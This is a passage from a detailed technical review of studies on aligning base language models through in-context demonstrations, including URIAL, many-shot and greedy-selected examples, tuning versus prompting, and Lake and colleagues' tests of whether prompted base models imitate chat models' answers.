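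Llama 3.1 8B fell to 2.13, close to the minimum of 1, with six demonstrations in which each question was paired with a neighbouring question's answer. The model may have learned from this regular shift to answer a question other than the last one in the prompt. Reading its answers would show whether it did. This explanation fits Llama, which scored higher with randomly chosen answers, but not Mistral, which scored 5.59 with six shifted answers and 1.50 with random ones from other categories.

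The random answers came from other instructions in the dataset. If a coding question received the answer to a different coding question, the content was wrong but the style was still suitable. If the answer came from another category, both the content and the style were wrong. For Mistral with three demonstrations, answers from the same category lowered the score by 0.75 points compared with the correct ones, and answers from another category lowered it by 2.86. Zhao and colleagues conclude that correct content and the right style both matter, especially style.

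"Style" has a broad meaning here, and the difference between the two conditions doesn't isolate tone or layout. A wrong answer from the same category also shows the right kind of task, such as writing working code for a programming question, and is closer to the question in subject. With six demonstrations, Mistral did worse with random answers from the same category than with shifted ones, the reverse of its result with three. Correct answers came first and answers alone second in every column, but the order of the mismatched conditions is less certain.

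With six demonstrations, the questions seem to matter more. Adding them to the answers raised the score by 0.41 points for Mistral and 0.83 for Llama. But Zhao and colleagues chose the three extra demonstrations because they produced high scores with their questions attached, so the comparison favors prompts that include the questions.

### Why random labels did so little harm

The low scores with wrong answers contrast sharply with the results of Min and colleagues, who tested classification and multiple-choice tasks on 26 datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Random labels lowered their models' scores by 0 to 5 points, with average drops of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. When every label was wrong, two models still kept at least 92% of the benefit of demonstrations in three of four tests. In the fourth test, GPT-J's score fell by nearly 10 points.

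One difference is how much a wrong answer changes the prompt. Suppose a demonstration wrongly labels an enthusiastic film review "negative". The label is still one of the two permitted words and is in the right place. A model that can already recognise enthusiasm needs little from the demonstration beyond the list of labels. A wrong 200-word reply, by contrast, gives the model extensive evidence that this assistant ignores what people ask.

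The scoring also differs. Min and colleagues took as the answer whichever permitted label the model gave the highest probability, which ruled out off-topic answers. Open-ended replies can go off topic, and GPT-4 gives them lower scores when they do.

The two sets of results are closer in their other tests. Replacing the sample inputs with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most cases. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the input. Unsuitable material in a demonstration could therefore substantially reduce performance in classification too. However, giving the labels without the inputs was overall no better than giving no demonstrations, whereas in Zhao and colleagues' test the answers alone worked almost as well as complete pairs. A complete answer, such as the one about turkeys, shows most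 of what a full demonstration would, but a label such as "negative" shows very little about the task.

### Up to 250 demonstrations

URIAL's three demonstrations fill about a thousand tokens, but newer models have room for many more. Mistral 7B v0.2 can take 32,000 tokens, or about 50 demonstrations, and Llama 3.1 8B can take 128,000, or more than 200. Zhao and colleagues filled this space with random examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 questions and answers that GPT-4 Turbo generated by combining skills such as "digital proficiency" and "developing training programs".

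First-turn scores on MT-Bench rose with the number of demonstrations up to about 10 to 20, then levelled off. Using more than 30 brought no clear benefit, and Llama's scores declined slightly beyond 100. Neither model matched its chat version's score. Keeping or dropping URIAL's own three demonstrations made no significant difference to this pattern.

Win rates on AlpacaEval also plateaued early. Llama 3.1 8B won 3.0% of comparisons with no demonstrations, 8.7% with one, 11.6% with three, 15.1% with ten and 15.5% with fifty. For Mistral, a single SkillMix example raised the win rate from 2.9% to 12.0%, and ten raised it to 14.9%.

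Three random SkillMix examples beat URIAL on AlpacaEval by more than four points for both models. Zhao and colleagues attribute such results to data quality, and random examples from another dataset, Evol-Instruct, did score lower than SkillMix on MT-Bench. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote the SkillMix answers and is also the model AlpacaEval compares against. A judge that is biased toward GPT-4 Turbo's way of answering would score a base model higher for imitating it.

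In translation and some other tasks, long prompts with many examples clearly help. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that a base model can infer a style of response from its prompt, but that the signal is too weak for it to gain much from many examples. Another possible explanation for the plateau is that a few examples are enough to convey a style, so more add little. Min and colleagues also found hardly any improvement beyond eight demonstrations in classification, and suggested that a model can recover the labels and format from a few examples.

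Output length may also limit what models learn from examples. Agarwal and Sarawagi (2025), in *The Missing Alignment Link of In-context Learning on Sequences*, tested how well models learn to convert one formal language into another from examples. Except with very short inputs, the models didn't learn consistently across all positions of the output. But converting an unfamiliar language is a different problem from answering in a familiar one, so this weakness may not explain the plateau in chat.

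### Choosing demonstrations by their scores

Since more random examples didn't help, Zhao and colleagues tried to find better ones. They added each of 100 SkillMix examples in turn to URIAL as a fourth demonstration, ran MT-Bench with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and kept the example with the highest first-turn score. They then searched for a fifth and a sixth among the candidates that had scored well enough. This method is called greedy selection because it never reconsiders earlier choices. For the final MT-Bench scores below, they went back to GPT-4 as the judge.

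| Prompt | Mistral 7B v0.2, MT-Bench | Mistral 7B v0.2, AlpacaEval | Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | 7.00 | 8.22% | 6.95 | 7.28% |
| One selected example added | 7.52 | 7.53% | 7.61 | 8.61% |
| Two added | 7.47 | 7.78% | 7.77 | 8.16% |
| Three added | 7.43 | 8.55% | 7.81 | 8.19% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the three selected examples closed about two thirds of the first-turn gap between URIAL's score and the chat version's 8.27. Most of the improvement came from the first example. For Mistral, one selected example matched the best score achieved with any number of random examples.

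These gains are probably overstated, because Zhao and colleagues chose the examples using the same 80 questions they used for the final scores. Changing the judge protects against choosing examples that happen to score well with GPT-4 Turbo, but not against choosing examples that happen to suit those questions. On AlpacaEval, Llama improved modestly, and Mistral did worse than with plain URIAL until the third example was added. Still, chance doesn't fully explain the gains, because most of the 100 candidate examples raised the MT-Bench score when added to URIAL.

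Selecting examples could also make up for weaker data. Random Evol-Instruct examples did worse than random SkillMix ones, but Mistral scored 7.69 with two selected Evol-Instruct examples, higher than with any the search had found in SkillMix. The resulting prompts didn't transfer reliably to other models. With three added examples, Mixtral 8x22B rose from 8.28 to 8.58, but a long-context version of Llama 2 7B fell from 5.19 to 5.10.

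### Demonstrations with a follow-up

The examples in URIAL and SkillMix are all single exchanges, which may explain the poor second-turn scores. In URIAL's prompt, the heading "# Query:" always introduces a new, unrelated request, so a base model may treat a user's follow-up under the same heading as unrelated too.

To test whether better examples would help, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o add a follow-up question and answer to each of URIAL's three examples. In other prompts, they kept the original three and added two-turn SkillMix examples, sometimes with a line to mark which examples had one turn and which had two.

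| Prompt | Mistral 7B v0.2, turn 1 | Mistral 7B v0.2, turn 2 | Llama 3.1 8B, turn 1 | Llama 3.1 8B, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 6.52 | 5.68 | 6.25 | 5.17 |
| URIAL | 6.99 | 5.55 | 6.95 | 5.31 |
| URIAL with follow-ups | 7.18 | 5.68 | 7.31 | 6.44 |
| URIAL and three two-turn examples | 7.46 | 5.88 | 7.21 | 6.43 |
| The same, with announcements | 7.20 | 6.31 | 7.22 | 6.71 |
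| Chat version | 8.06 | 7.21 | 8.27 | 7.73 |

Adding follow-ups to URIAL closed almost half of Llama's second-turn gap but barely helped Mistral, whose gain of 0.13 is within the noise. The announcements added another 0.43 points for Mistral and 0.28 for Llama, perhaps by indicating that a conversation can continue past the first answer. Using six two-turn examples instead of three brought no further gain.

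So part of the weakness on second turns comes from what the prompt shows, and a better prompt can correct that part. With the best of these prompts, both models still trailed their chat versions by about a point or slightly less.

### Tuning on the same examples

Meta, Mistral and OpenAI trained their chat models on far more data than any prompt can hold, so comparing those models with URIAL can't show whether tuning or prompting makes better use of an example. Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods on equal terms by drawing random SkillMix examples and either putting them in the prompt or tuning the base model on them. They tested both methods with 3 examples up to as many as fitted in the prompt, and tested tuning with larger sets, up to all 4,000.

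On the first turn, prompting and tuning performed almost identically for Mistral 7B v0.2 with up to 50 examples. Beyond that, only tuning kept improving. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompting score, which took only 20 or 30. Prompting can therefore make more efficient use of a small set of good examples.

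On the second turn, tuning on more examples raised scores, whereas putting more examples in the prompt lowered them, eventually to below those of the base model with no demonstrations. The tuned Mistral nearly matched its chat version. Both methods used the same single-turn examples, so the tuned models had applied what they learned to multi-turn conversations, which their new training data didn't include.

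Zhao and colleagues conclude that tuning generalises better and that prompting overfits to the style of the examples. Part of the difference may come from what the context contains at the second turn. A tuned model's context holds only the user's conversation, while a prompted model's also holds dozens of unrelated exchanges, none of which continues past one answer. This would explain why second turns were worse with demonstrations than without them. It can't explain why tuning made second turns better than the base model's, which suggests a real gain from training.

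The same demonstrations did not help a model that had already had this training. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 scored 7.92 on the first turn with an empty prompt, 7.80 with URIAL's rules and 7.58 with the complete prompt. With only the demonstration questions, its score fell to 4.29. Zhao and colleagues found that it sometimes answered all of these questions along with the user's. A base model would be less likely to do this because it has not been trained to act as an assistant.

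They also measured how far each method shifted the base model's next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(t) log[P(t)/Q(t)], where P and Q are two sets of probabilities and the sum is over all tokens t. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical. They calculated it along 25 existing SkillMix answers, so no model had to write its own.

URIAL changed the probabilities substantially only for the first few tokens of an answer, and the divergence then dropped to nearly zero. Liu and colleagues had found the same with their demonstrations on Llama 2 7B. Tuning changed the probabilities throughout the answer, and changed them more when it used all 4,000 examples. Even tuning on three examples moved the model further from its base version than URIAL did, although Mistral's first-turn score was almost the same whether three examples were used for training or included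 in the prompt.

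## Imitating one chat model with its own answers, similar examples and summaries

A base model can score well on MT-Bench without answering as any particular chat model would. Lake and colleagues (2024, presented at NAACL 2025) ran a stricter test of whether a prompted base model can reproduce one chat model's answers. With their best prompt, the closest of five answers by Llama 2 7B was nearly as similar to Llama 2 Chat's answer as Llama 2 Chat's own answers are to one another. But that prompt included a summary of the answer Llama 2 7B was supposed to match.

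### One chat answer and several base answers

The attempt followed from an earlier finding in the same paper that a single answer by Llama 2 Chat often gathered what the base model had spread over several. When asked which medicine to take for a cold, the base model recommended painkillers in one answer, recommended rest and fluids in another, and produced a block of JSON in a third. Llama 2 Chat covered medicines and home remedies in one answer. Material that appeared only in the base model's answers was usually unhelpful. On yes-or-no controversies, the base model mostly took one side, while the chat model mostly presented both. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of coverage Overton pluralism. However, in a study with 1,209 people in the US, *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues) found that models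 averaged only 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1 on a measure of viewpoint coverage. According to *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), some of the lost variation was also useful, because disagreement among a model's answers can reveal that it is unsure.

If a chat model mainly selects and combines what its base model can already generate, the right prompt might get the same answers from the base model.

### The questions and the models

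Lake and colleagues used two sets of questions that allow more than one good answer. The larger one, ConflictingQA, has 434 short questions on disputed subjects, such as "Can you inherit genes for talent and skill?" It comes from *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), for which Wan, Wallace and Klein had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions in 191 categories and paired them with web pages arguing for each side. Lake and colleagues gave their models only the questions.

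The smaller set has 50 questions from LIMA, whose prompts came partly from forums such as Reddit and partly from its own authors. Lake and colleagues hand-picked questions with several valid answers, such as "How can I improve my time management skills?", and left out coding, rewriting and summarising.

Llama 2 7B was the student of Llama 2 7B Chat, and Mistral 7B v0.1 was the student of Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2. The Mistral models come from different releases, so that student isn't the exact base model behind its teacher. Lake and colleagues sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.5 with a repetition penalty of 1.1, and cut them off at 768 tokens. They gave the chat models the question without any system rules.

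### Seven prompts

To compare the prompts, let x be the test question, R be URIAL's rules, and u₁, u₂ and u₃ be URIAL's three questions (about torturing a friend, interrogating a suspect and renewable energy). H(u) is a human-written answer to u, T(u) is the teacher's answer, and S(u) is a summary of the teacher's answer.

| Prompt | Contents, in order |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | x |
| Human answers | R; u₁, H(u₁); u₂, H(u₂); u₃, H(u₃); x |
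| Teacher answers | R; u₁, T(u₁); u₂, T(u₂); u₃, T(u₃); x |
| Random in-domain examples | R; r₁, T(r₁); r₂, T(r₂); r₃, T(r₃); x |
| Nearest neighbours by question | R; n₁, T(n₁); n₂, T(n₂); n₃, T(n₃); x |
| Nearest neighbours by answer | R; m₁, T(m₁); m₂, T(m₂); m₃, T(m₃); x |
| Summary hints | R; u₁, S(u₁), T(u₁); u₂, S(u₂), T(u₂); u₃, S(u₃), T(u₃); x, S(x) |

The questions r, n and m come from the same dataset as x but are never x itself. The r questions are chosen at random. The n questions are the three most similar to x, according to a model that turns texts into vectors. The m questions are those to which the teacher gave an answer similar to its answer to x, according to the same model.

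Lake and colleagues call the last two prompts in the table "oracle" prompts because building them requires the teacher's answer to the test question. The nearest-neighbour prompt uses that answer only to choose the examples and does not include any of it. The summary prompt includes a condensed version of it directly before the student's answer.

The prompt with human answers adds both rules and demonstrations to the zero-shot prompt. The paper's formulas leave out the rules, but its URIAL template includes them, and the random and nearest-neighbour prompts, for which it gives no template, presumably do too. In Huang and colleagues' tests, rules changed judge scores very little once a prompt had demonstrations, so the demonstrations probably account for most of the difference here too.

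Replacing the human answers with the teacher's gives the student examples of the teacher's typical length and caution as well as its wording. Llama 2 Chat's answer on renewable energy lists ten sources instead of five. Its answer about the detective gives ten techniques instead of six, after a stern opening that describes the model as "a responsible AI language model".

GPT-4 wrote the summaries. Its instructions asked for two or three sentences, without direct quotations, that include everything a person would need "to write a similar answer relying just on the information in the summary". The finished prompt looks roughly like this, shortened and with an invented summary for the test question:

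> (URIAL's rules, then two questions with summaries and answers.) Query: What are some common types of renewable energy? Summary: The main sources are sunlight, wind, moving water, heat from the Earth and organic matter. Each has benefits and limits. Answer: Certainly! Here are some common types: 1. Solar Energy: … 2. Wind Energy: … Query: Is Pluto a planet? Summary: Pluto lost its status in 2006, because it has not cleared its orbit of other objects. Some astronomers still dispute the definition. Answer:

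### How the study measures similarity

To compare two answers, a program removes very common words such as "the" and "into", reduces the remaining words to their stems, and ignores repetitions. Each answer becomes a set of stems, A or B. Their lexical similarity, also called Jaccard similarity, is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of stems found in both answers divided by the number found in at least one.

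For example, the sentences "Solar panels convert sunlight into electricity" and "Panels on roofs turn sunlight into electricity" have five stems each (solar, panel, convert, sunlight and electricity in the first, and panel, roof, turn, sunlight and electricity in the second). They share three of the seven different stems, so their similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. "Convert" and "turn" count as different, although they mean the same here.

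Self-similarity applies this measure to answers from one model. The model answers each question five times, and the program averages the similarity over the ten possible pairs of answers. Lake and colleagues then average over all questions. Llama 2 Chat had a self-similarity of 0.34 on the LIMA questions and 0.36 on ConflictingQA. For comparison, two answers that have 200 stems each and share half of them have a similarity of only 100/300, or 0.33.

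To compare a student with its teacher, Lake and colleagues take one answer from the teacher and five from the student for each question. They score the question by the similarity of the student's closest answer to the teacher's, which the paper calls Max-Sim, and then average the scores over all questions. For example, if the five similarities are 0.16, 0.21, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.33, Max-Sim is 0.33, while the average is 0.24. Lake and colleagues chose the maximum because they expected a base model to vary more than a chat model even with a good prompt, and wanted to know whether some of its answers come close to the teacher's.

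The prompts did make the student more consistent. On the LIMA questions, Llama 2 7B's self-similarity rose from 0.11 with the zero-shot prompt to 0.24 with human answers, 0.27 with teacher answers and 0.30 with summaries. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found a similar effect when they asked base models for metaphors. With suitable prompts, the models converged on a few images, much as instruction-tuned models do.

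### Llama 2 and its chat version

The table gives the best-of-five similarity between Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat, and the average length in words of the student's answers. The last row shows the teacher's self-similarity.

| Prompt | LIMA, similarity | LIMA, words | ConflictingQA, similarity | ConflictingQA, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.17 | 149 | 0.11 | 35 |
| Human answers | 0.25 | 260 | 0.24 | 203 |
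| Teacher answers | 0.28 | 408 | 0.26 | 272 |
| Random in-domain examples | 0.29 | 412 | 0.27 | 294 |
| Nearest neighbours by question | 0.28 | 421 | 0.27 | 320 |
| Nearest neighbours by answer | 0.28 | 418 | 0.27 | 324 |
| Summary hints | 0.33 | 416 | 0.31 | 314 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat itself | 0.34 | 551 | 0.36 | 412 |

On the LIMA questions, the student with summaries came within 0.01 of the teacher's self-similarity. This comparison favors the student because it uses the student's best answer but the teacher's average. The student's average was 0.28 on LIMA and 0.25 on ConflictingQA.

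We can see how much each ingredient contributed by comparing prompts that differ by one change. The first change adds human answers to the zero-shot prompt, the second replaces them with teacher answers, and the third adds summaries to the teacher answers. The prompts with in-domain examples aren't part of this sequence because the summary prompt goes back to URIAL's three fixed questions.

On LIMA, the similarity rose by 0.16 in total. Rules and human-written answers added 0.08 (50%), replacing the human-written answers with the teacher's added 0.03 (19%), and the summaries added 0.05 (31%). On ConflictingQA, the similarity rose by 0.20 in total. Rules and human-written answers added 0.13 (65%), the teacher's answers added 0.02 (10%), and the summaries added 0.05 (25%).

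So the largest gain came from a prompt that contained nothing written by the teacher, partly because the starting score was so low. Without demonstrations, Llama 2 7B often answered the controversies with little more than a yes or no, which shares few stems with the teacher's answer. Any prompt that produces a full answer would raise the score considerably.

Length may also explain part of the 0.02 or 0.03 gained from the teacher's own answers. On LIMA, the student's answers grew from 260 words to 408 at this step, much closer to the teacher's 551. The gain from the summaries can't be due to length. They raised similarity by 0.05 on LIMA while adding only 8 words. On ConflictingQA they added 42 words, but the nearest-neighbour prompts produced slightly longer answers than the summaries did and reached a similarity of only 0.27.

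These shares are approximate because the paper rounds similarities to two decimals, so a step of 0.03 could be anything between 0.02 and 0.04. They also depend on scoring only the best of five answers. A base model with a zero-shot prompt is erratic, and taking its best answer nearly doubles its score on LIMA, from an average of 0.09 to 0.17. If we use averages instead, the first step accounts for 58% of the rise on LIMA and 76% on ConflictingQA, and the summaries' share falls to 21% and 14%. The summaries raised the student's best score a little more than its average score.

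### Nearest neighbours against random examples

Lake and colleagues' figures hardly support their claim that choosing examples for each question further increases similarity. Compared with using the teacher's answers to URIAL's three questions as examples, choosing the examples with the most similar questions raised Llama 2's similarity by 0.01 on ConflictingQA and not at all on LIMA. Random examples from the same dataset did as well on ConflictingQA and 0.01 better on LIMA. Any small gain therefore came from using the teacher's answers to other questions of the same kind, and searching for similar questions added nothing.

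The results for Mistral are similar. Nearest neighbours by question scored 0.01 higher than random examples on ConflictingQA and the same on LIMA. Each of the two methods beat URIAL's fixed questions in two of the four combinations of model and dataset, by 0.01 each time. Differences of this size mean little, particularly as the LIMA set has only 50 questions. The paper also lists the random prompt among its fixed ones, which suggests that all questions in a dataset shared a single random draw of three examples. Another draw might have scored slightly higher or lower.

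In-domain examples did affect length. On ConflictingQA, Mistral Instruct's answers averaged 178 words. Its student's answers averaged 236 words with the teacher's answers to URIAL's questions, 162 with random in-domain examples and 171 with nearest neighbours. Llama 2's student had been writing too little, and in-domain examples made its answers longer. The examples evidently showed the student how much the teacher writes in reply to a short controversial question, and random ones worked nearly as well as nearest neighbours.

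Similar examples may still help a student, because a search can only find a close match if the dataset contains one. For each LIMA question, there were only 49 others to choose from, so the nearest neighbour of "Why can parrots talk?" may have nothing to do with birds. If the questions in ConflictingQA are spread evenly over Wan and colleagues' 191 categories, there are only two or three in each. Han searched 9,716 prompts and found that retrieved examples clearly beat random ones, while Hua and colleagues searched a pool of 40 examples and found almost no benefit from retrieval.

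The search by answer selected examples using the teacher's answer to the test question, yet it did no better than the search by question. On LIMA, it scored 0.01 below random examples with both students. Selecting examples this way gained nothing, but putting a summary of the same answer in the prompt gained 0.05. The student needed the information itself, or at least couldn't recover it from the teacher's answers to the neighbouring questions.

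### Mistral and its teacher

The results for Mistral 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct depend much more on the summaries. The table shows the best similarity among the five answers, with the average in brackets.

| Prompt | LIMA | ConflictingQA |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.23 (0.16) | 0.23 (0.14) |
| Human answers | 0.26 (0.22) | 0.26 (0.21) |
| Teacher answers | 0.29 (0.25) | 0.28 (0.23) |
| Random in-domain examples | 0.29 (0.25) | 0.28 (0.23) |
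| Nearest neighbours by question | 0.29 (0.25) | 0.29 (0.23) |
| Nearest neighbours by answer | 0.28 (0.25) | 0.29 (0.24) |
| Summary hints | 0.35 (0.31) | 0.35 (0.29) |
| Self-similarity of Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 | 0.35 |

Mistral's total rise was 0.12 on both datasets. Rules and human answers account for a quarter of it on each, compared with half or more for Llama 2. Mistral had less to gain from them because it already wrote fuller answers without demonstrations, 103 words on ConflictingQA and 208 on LIMA. On LIMA, the teacher's answers contributed another 25% of the rise and the summaries 50%. On ConflictingQA, the shares were 17% and 58%.

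On LIMA, the student's average similarity of 0.31 is higher than the teacher's self-similarity of 0.29, so the student's answers were on average closer to the teacher's answers than a second set of answers by the teacher would have been. This is possible because the student has an outline of the points in the teacher's first answer, while the teacher, Mistral Instruct, starts each new answer from the question alone and may choose different points. Even if a student with summaries matches or exceeds the teacher's self-similarity, that doesn't show that it would have chosen the same points without them.

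Without summaries, the best Mistral prompts reached 0.29 on both datasets. On LIMA, this equals the teacher's self-similarity, but only when the student is scored on the best of its five answers.

### Answers about Pluto and entropy

Lake and colleagues print several answers in full. Each similarity below is between one answer by Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 Chat's answer to the same ConflictingQA question.

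| Prompt | "Is Pluto a planet?" | "Does the entropy of the universe always increase?" |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Human answers | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Nearest neighbours by question | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Summary hints | 0.33 | 0.50 |

With the zero-shot prompt, the whole answer about Pluto was "Pluto is NOT a planet." With nearest neighbours, the student described how astronomers discovered and later reclassified Pluto, listed the three criteria for a planet as numbered points, and explained which of them Pluto fails. Llama 2 Chat's answer had almost the same content and a similar numbered list.

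The answer with a summary was less like the teacher's. The student opened it by thanking the user and describing itself as "an artificial intelligence language model". Llama 2 Chat's answer about Pluto had no such opening, but its answer about the detective, which was among the demonstrations, did. The student probably copied the opening from there. It also lowered the similarity by adding facts missing from the teacher's answer, such as the name of Pluto's discoverer.

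On entropy, the three longer answers all describe a case in which something's entropy decreases. With human answers in the prompt, the student's example was a glass of hot water in a freezer. With nearest neighbours, it was a pendulum in a clock tower. With a summary, it was a machine that uses fuel, which is also the example in Llama 2 Chat's answer and very likely came from the summary. Llama 2 Chat's answer, after first stating the opposite, concludes that the entropy of the universe doesn't necessarily always increase, while the student's concludes that it does.

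Lake and colleagues describe the nearest-neighbour answer about Pluto, which had a similarity of 0.45, as a close match in content and format. They infer that the similarities in their experiments are high enough to count as imitation. But Llama 2 averaged only 0.27 to 0.33 with in-domain examples or summaries. They present the Pluto answer produced with human-written demonstrations as a weaker match, yet it scored 0.34, higher than the average for any of their Llama 2 prompts.

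### Ratings of the match by GPT-4

Lake and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate how well the answers by Llama 2 7B with summaries matched the teacher's. A 0 meant little match, a 1 meant matching content in a different format, and a 2 meant a match in both. Over 30 prompts from each dataset, the average was 1.73 on LIMA and 1.40 on ConflictingQA. These averages imply that at least 22 of the LIMA answers and between 12 and 21 of the ConflictingQA answers received a 2. When they read the answers themselves, they also found that those on ConflictingQA strayed from the teacher's style more often.

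These ratings are better evidence of a match than 0.33 or 0.31 on its own, since they don't depend on the exact choice of words. But they have no baseline. Lake and colleagues report no ratings for the other prompts, so we can't tell how much the summaries improved the match, and none for two answers by the teacher to the same question. The instructions to GPT-4 also put more weight on structure than the description of the scale suggests. GPT-4 had to judge whether two answers "essentially match in the structure of their responses", and the instructions' example of a 2 was a pair of answers that both say yes and then list similar points.

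It is also slightly unclear which prompt produced the answers GPT-4 rated. The text calls it "kNN Prompts and Summary Input", which suggests that it combined nearest neighbours with summaries, but the formula and the template for the summary prompt use URIAL's fixed questions. If the prompt was a combined one, the ratings apply to a student that had more help than the one in the tables above.

### How far the conclusion reaches

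Lake and colleagues conclude that a base model given demonstrations and hints can produce answers as similar to a chat model's answers as those are to each other. In their view, current alignment methods "capture but do not extend" the useful, assistant-like part of what a base model can already do, which supports the superficial alignment hypothesis. GPT-4 also rated the Llama 2 students higher on most criteria when the teacher's answers replaced the human-written ones.

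The results support much of this. Three fixed demonstrations, with no information about the test question, raised Llama 2 7B's similarity to its teacher from 0.17 to 0.28 on LIMA, where the teacher's self-similarity was 0.34. When the student read about renewable energy and then wrote about time management or parrots, the content must have come from the base model. The summaries closed most of the remaining gap, but the student no longer had to choose most of its points itself.

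The study has other limits, most of which Lake and colleagues acknowledge. Both datasets are in English and consist of questions with several acceptable answers. None of the models has more than 7 billion parameters, and Lake and colleagues expect that larger models, or models with more alignment training, might behave differently. Ponce and Etchegoyhen's results with Llama 3.1 8B, where URIAL closed only a third of the gap in judge scores, suggest that this caution is justified. Lake and colleagues also call word overlap and GPT-4's ratings imperfect measures of meaning, but say they found no better one that worked reliably.

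The choice of questions probably favoured the students. Lake and colleagues removed coding, among other tasks, from LIMA and excluded questions with a single correct answer, such as most mathematics problems. Training improved later chat models most in these areas. A student that can explain why Pluto lost its status as a planet may still be unable to solve a problem that its teacher can, and a test made up of questions about opinions and advice wouldn't reveal this.

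## Learned style or leaked content: how to tell them apart

Llama 2 7B came close to matching Llama 2 Chat's answer when its prompt included a summary of that answer. The prompt may have drawn out a chat model's way of answering, or the summary may have supplied the chat model's points. These explanations lead to different predictions, and the appendix to Lake and colleagues' paper contains enough figures to check several of those predictions. The comparisons and calculations below use those figures but are not in the paper.

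### Similarity to a chat model that had no part in the prompt

Lake and colleagues scored each student against both Llama 2 Chat and Mistral Instruct, although only one was its teacher. A prompt that brings out a general assistant style should make the student more similar to both models, while a prompt that leaks the teacher's content should mainly make it more similar to the teacher.

In the table, the first number in each cell is the student's best-of-five similarity to its own teacher, and the second is its similarity to the other chat model.

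| Prompt | Llama 2, LIMA | Llama 2, ConflictingQA | Mistral, LIMA | Mistral, ConflictingQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.11 / 0.13 | 0.23 / 0.23 | 0.23 / 0.20 |
| Human answers | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.26 / 0.25 |
| Teacher answers | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.26 / 0.24 | 0.29 / 0.28 | 0.28 / 0.28 |
| Summary hints | 0.33 / 0.26 | 0.31 / 0.22 | 0.35 / 0.28 | 0.35 / 0.27 |

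On the LIMA questions, human-written demonstrations raised Llama 2's similarity to both chat models from 0.17 to 0.25. Replacing them with the teacher's answers raised both similarities further, and by nearly as much for the other chat model as for the teacher. So the teacher's answers mostly made Llama 2 more like chat models in general.

The summaries, by contrast, raised the similarity to the teacher by 0.05 to 0.07 in all four columns, while the similarity to the other chat model stayed the same in one column and fell by 0.01 or 0.02 in the other three.

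This gain more likely comes from the points in the summaries than from style. Llama 2 Chat has mannerisms that Mistral Instruct lacks, but the teacher's three answers, which appear in both prompts, already gave the student examples of them. The summary prompt adds only the summaries, and a few sentences without quotations carry little of a teacher's layout or tone.

Length can distort this comparison. When random in-domain examples made Mistral's answers on ConflictingQA shorter, their similarity to the verbose Llama 2 Chat's answers fell from 0.28 to 0.25, although their similarity to the answers of Mistral's own teacher didn't change. But the summaries made the answers longer in all four cases, by 8 to 46 words, so shorter answers can't explain why the gain didn't carry over.

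The appendix also compares the two chat models with each other, which gives a baseline for judging the students. On LIMA, Mistral Instruct's answers had an average similarity of 0.26 to Llama 2 Chat's, while the Llama 2 student averaged 0.24 with the teacher's answers as demonstrations. On ConflictingQA, the figures were 0.21 and 0.22. Without any hint about the answer, the base model was about as similar to Llama 2 Chat as another company's chat model was. This is good evidence that it had learned to answer like a chat model, but not like Llama 2 Chat in particular.

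### Closer than the teacher's own second answer

If a student learned to answer exactly as its teacher does, with the same variation between attempts, its answers would be as similar to the teacher's, on average, as the teacher's answers are to each other (the teacher's self-similarity).

With summaries, Mistral exceeded this level on the LIMA questions, scoring 0.31 against 0.29. General habits learned from the teacher can't easily explain that, because the teacher has all of them and still scored lower. The outline in the prompt is the likelier cause.

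Another possible explanation is that the teacher's answers vary around a typical answer, so a student that always writes something near the typical one could score higher than the teacher. Mistral's answers did become more consistent when summaries were added, as their self-similarity rose from 0.31 to 0.38. But their self-similarity was already above the teacher's without summaries, when their average similarity to the teacher was only 0.25, so consistency alone wasn't enough.

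All this assumes that GPT-4 summarised the same answer that served as the reference for scoring. The paper doesn't say so outright, although its notation suggests it. The reference was evidently one of the teacher's five sampled answers. When Lake and colleagues scored Llama 2 Chat's five answers on LIMA against the reference, the best similarity was 1.00 and the average 0.47. That is what one expects if one of the five is the reference itself and the other four have the usual similarity of 0.34:

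(1 + 4 × 0.34) / 5 = 0.47

The same calculation reproduces the averages for ConflictingQA and for Mistral Instruct. If the summary had come from one of the five answers other than the reference, Mistral's answer would have had to be more similar to a reference it was given no information about than the teacher's answers are to each other. The student's answer about entropy, which borrows the example of a machine that uses fuel, also suggests that the summarised answer was the reference. The study's released code could confirm this.

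Scoring the same student answers against the teacher's other four answers would be an easy check. The average should stay around 0.31 if Mistral's answers resemble the teacher's typical answer, and fall if the summary made them more like one particular answer.

For the other three combinations of student and dataset, the averages with summaries were 0.06 to 0.11 below the teacher's self-similarity. This doesn't rule out leakage, because a student can receive the teacher's points and still differ from the teacher in wording, length and detail.

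### More similar but hardly better

If the summaries had taught the student to answer more like an assistant, its answers should also have improved. We can check this with GPT-4's quality ratings of the Llama 2 students. The table gives the helpfulness score and the average of all five criteria.

| Prompt | LIMA, helpfulness | LIMA, average | ConflictingQA, helpfulness | ConflictingQA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
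| Human answers | 4.34 | 4.22 | 4.00 | 3.87 |
| Teacher answers | 4.56 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.08 |
| Nearest neighbours by question | 4.74 | 4.50 | 4.41 | 4.17 |
| Summary hints | 4.60 | 4.44 | 4.38 | 4.21 |
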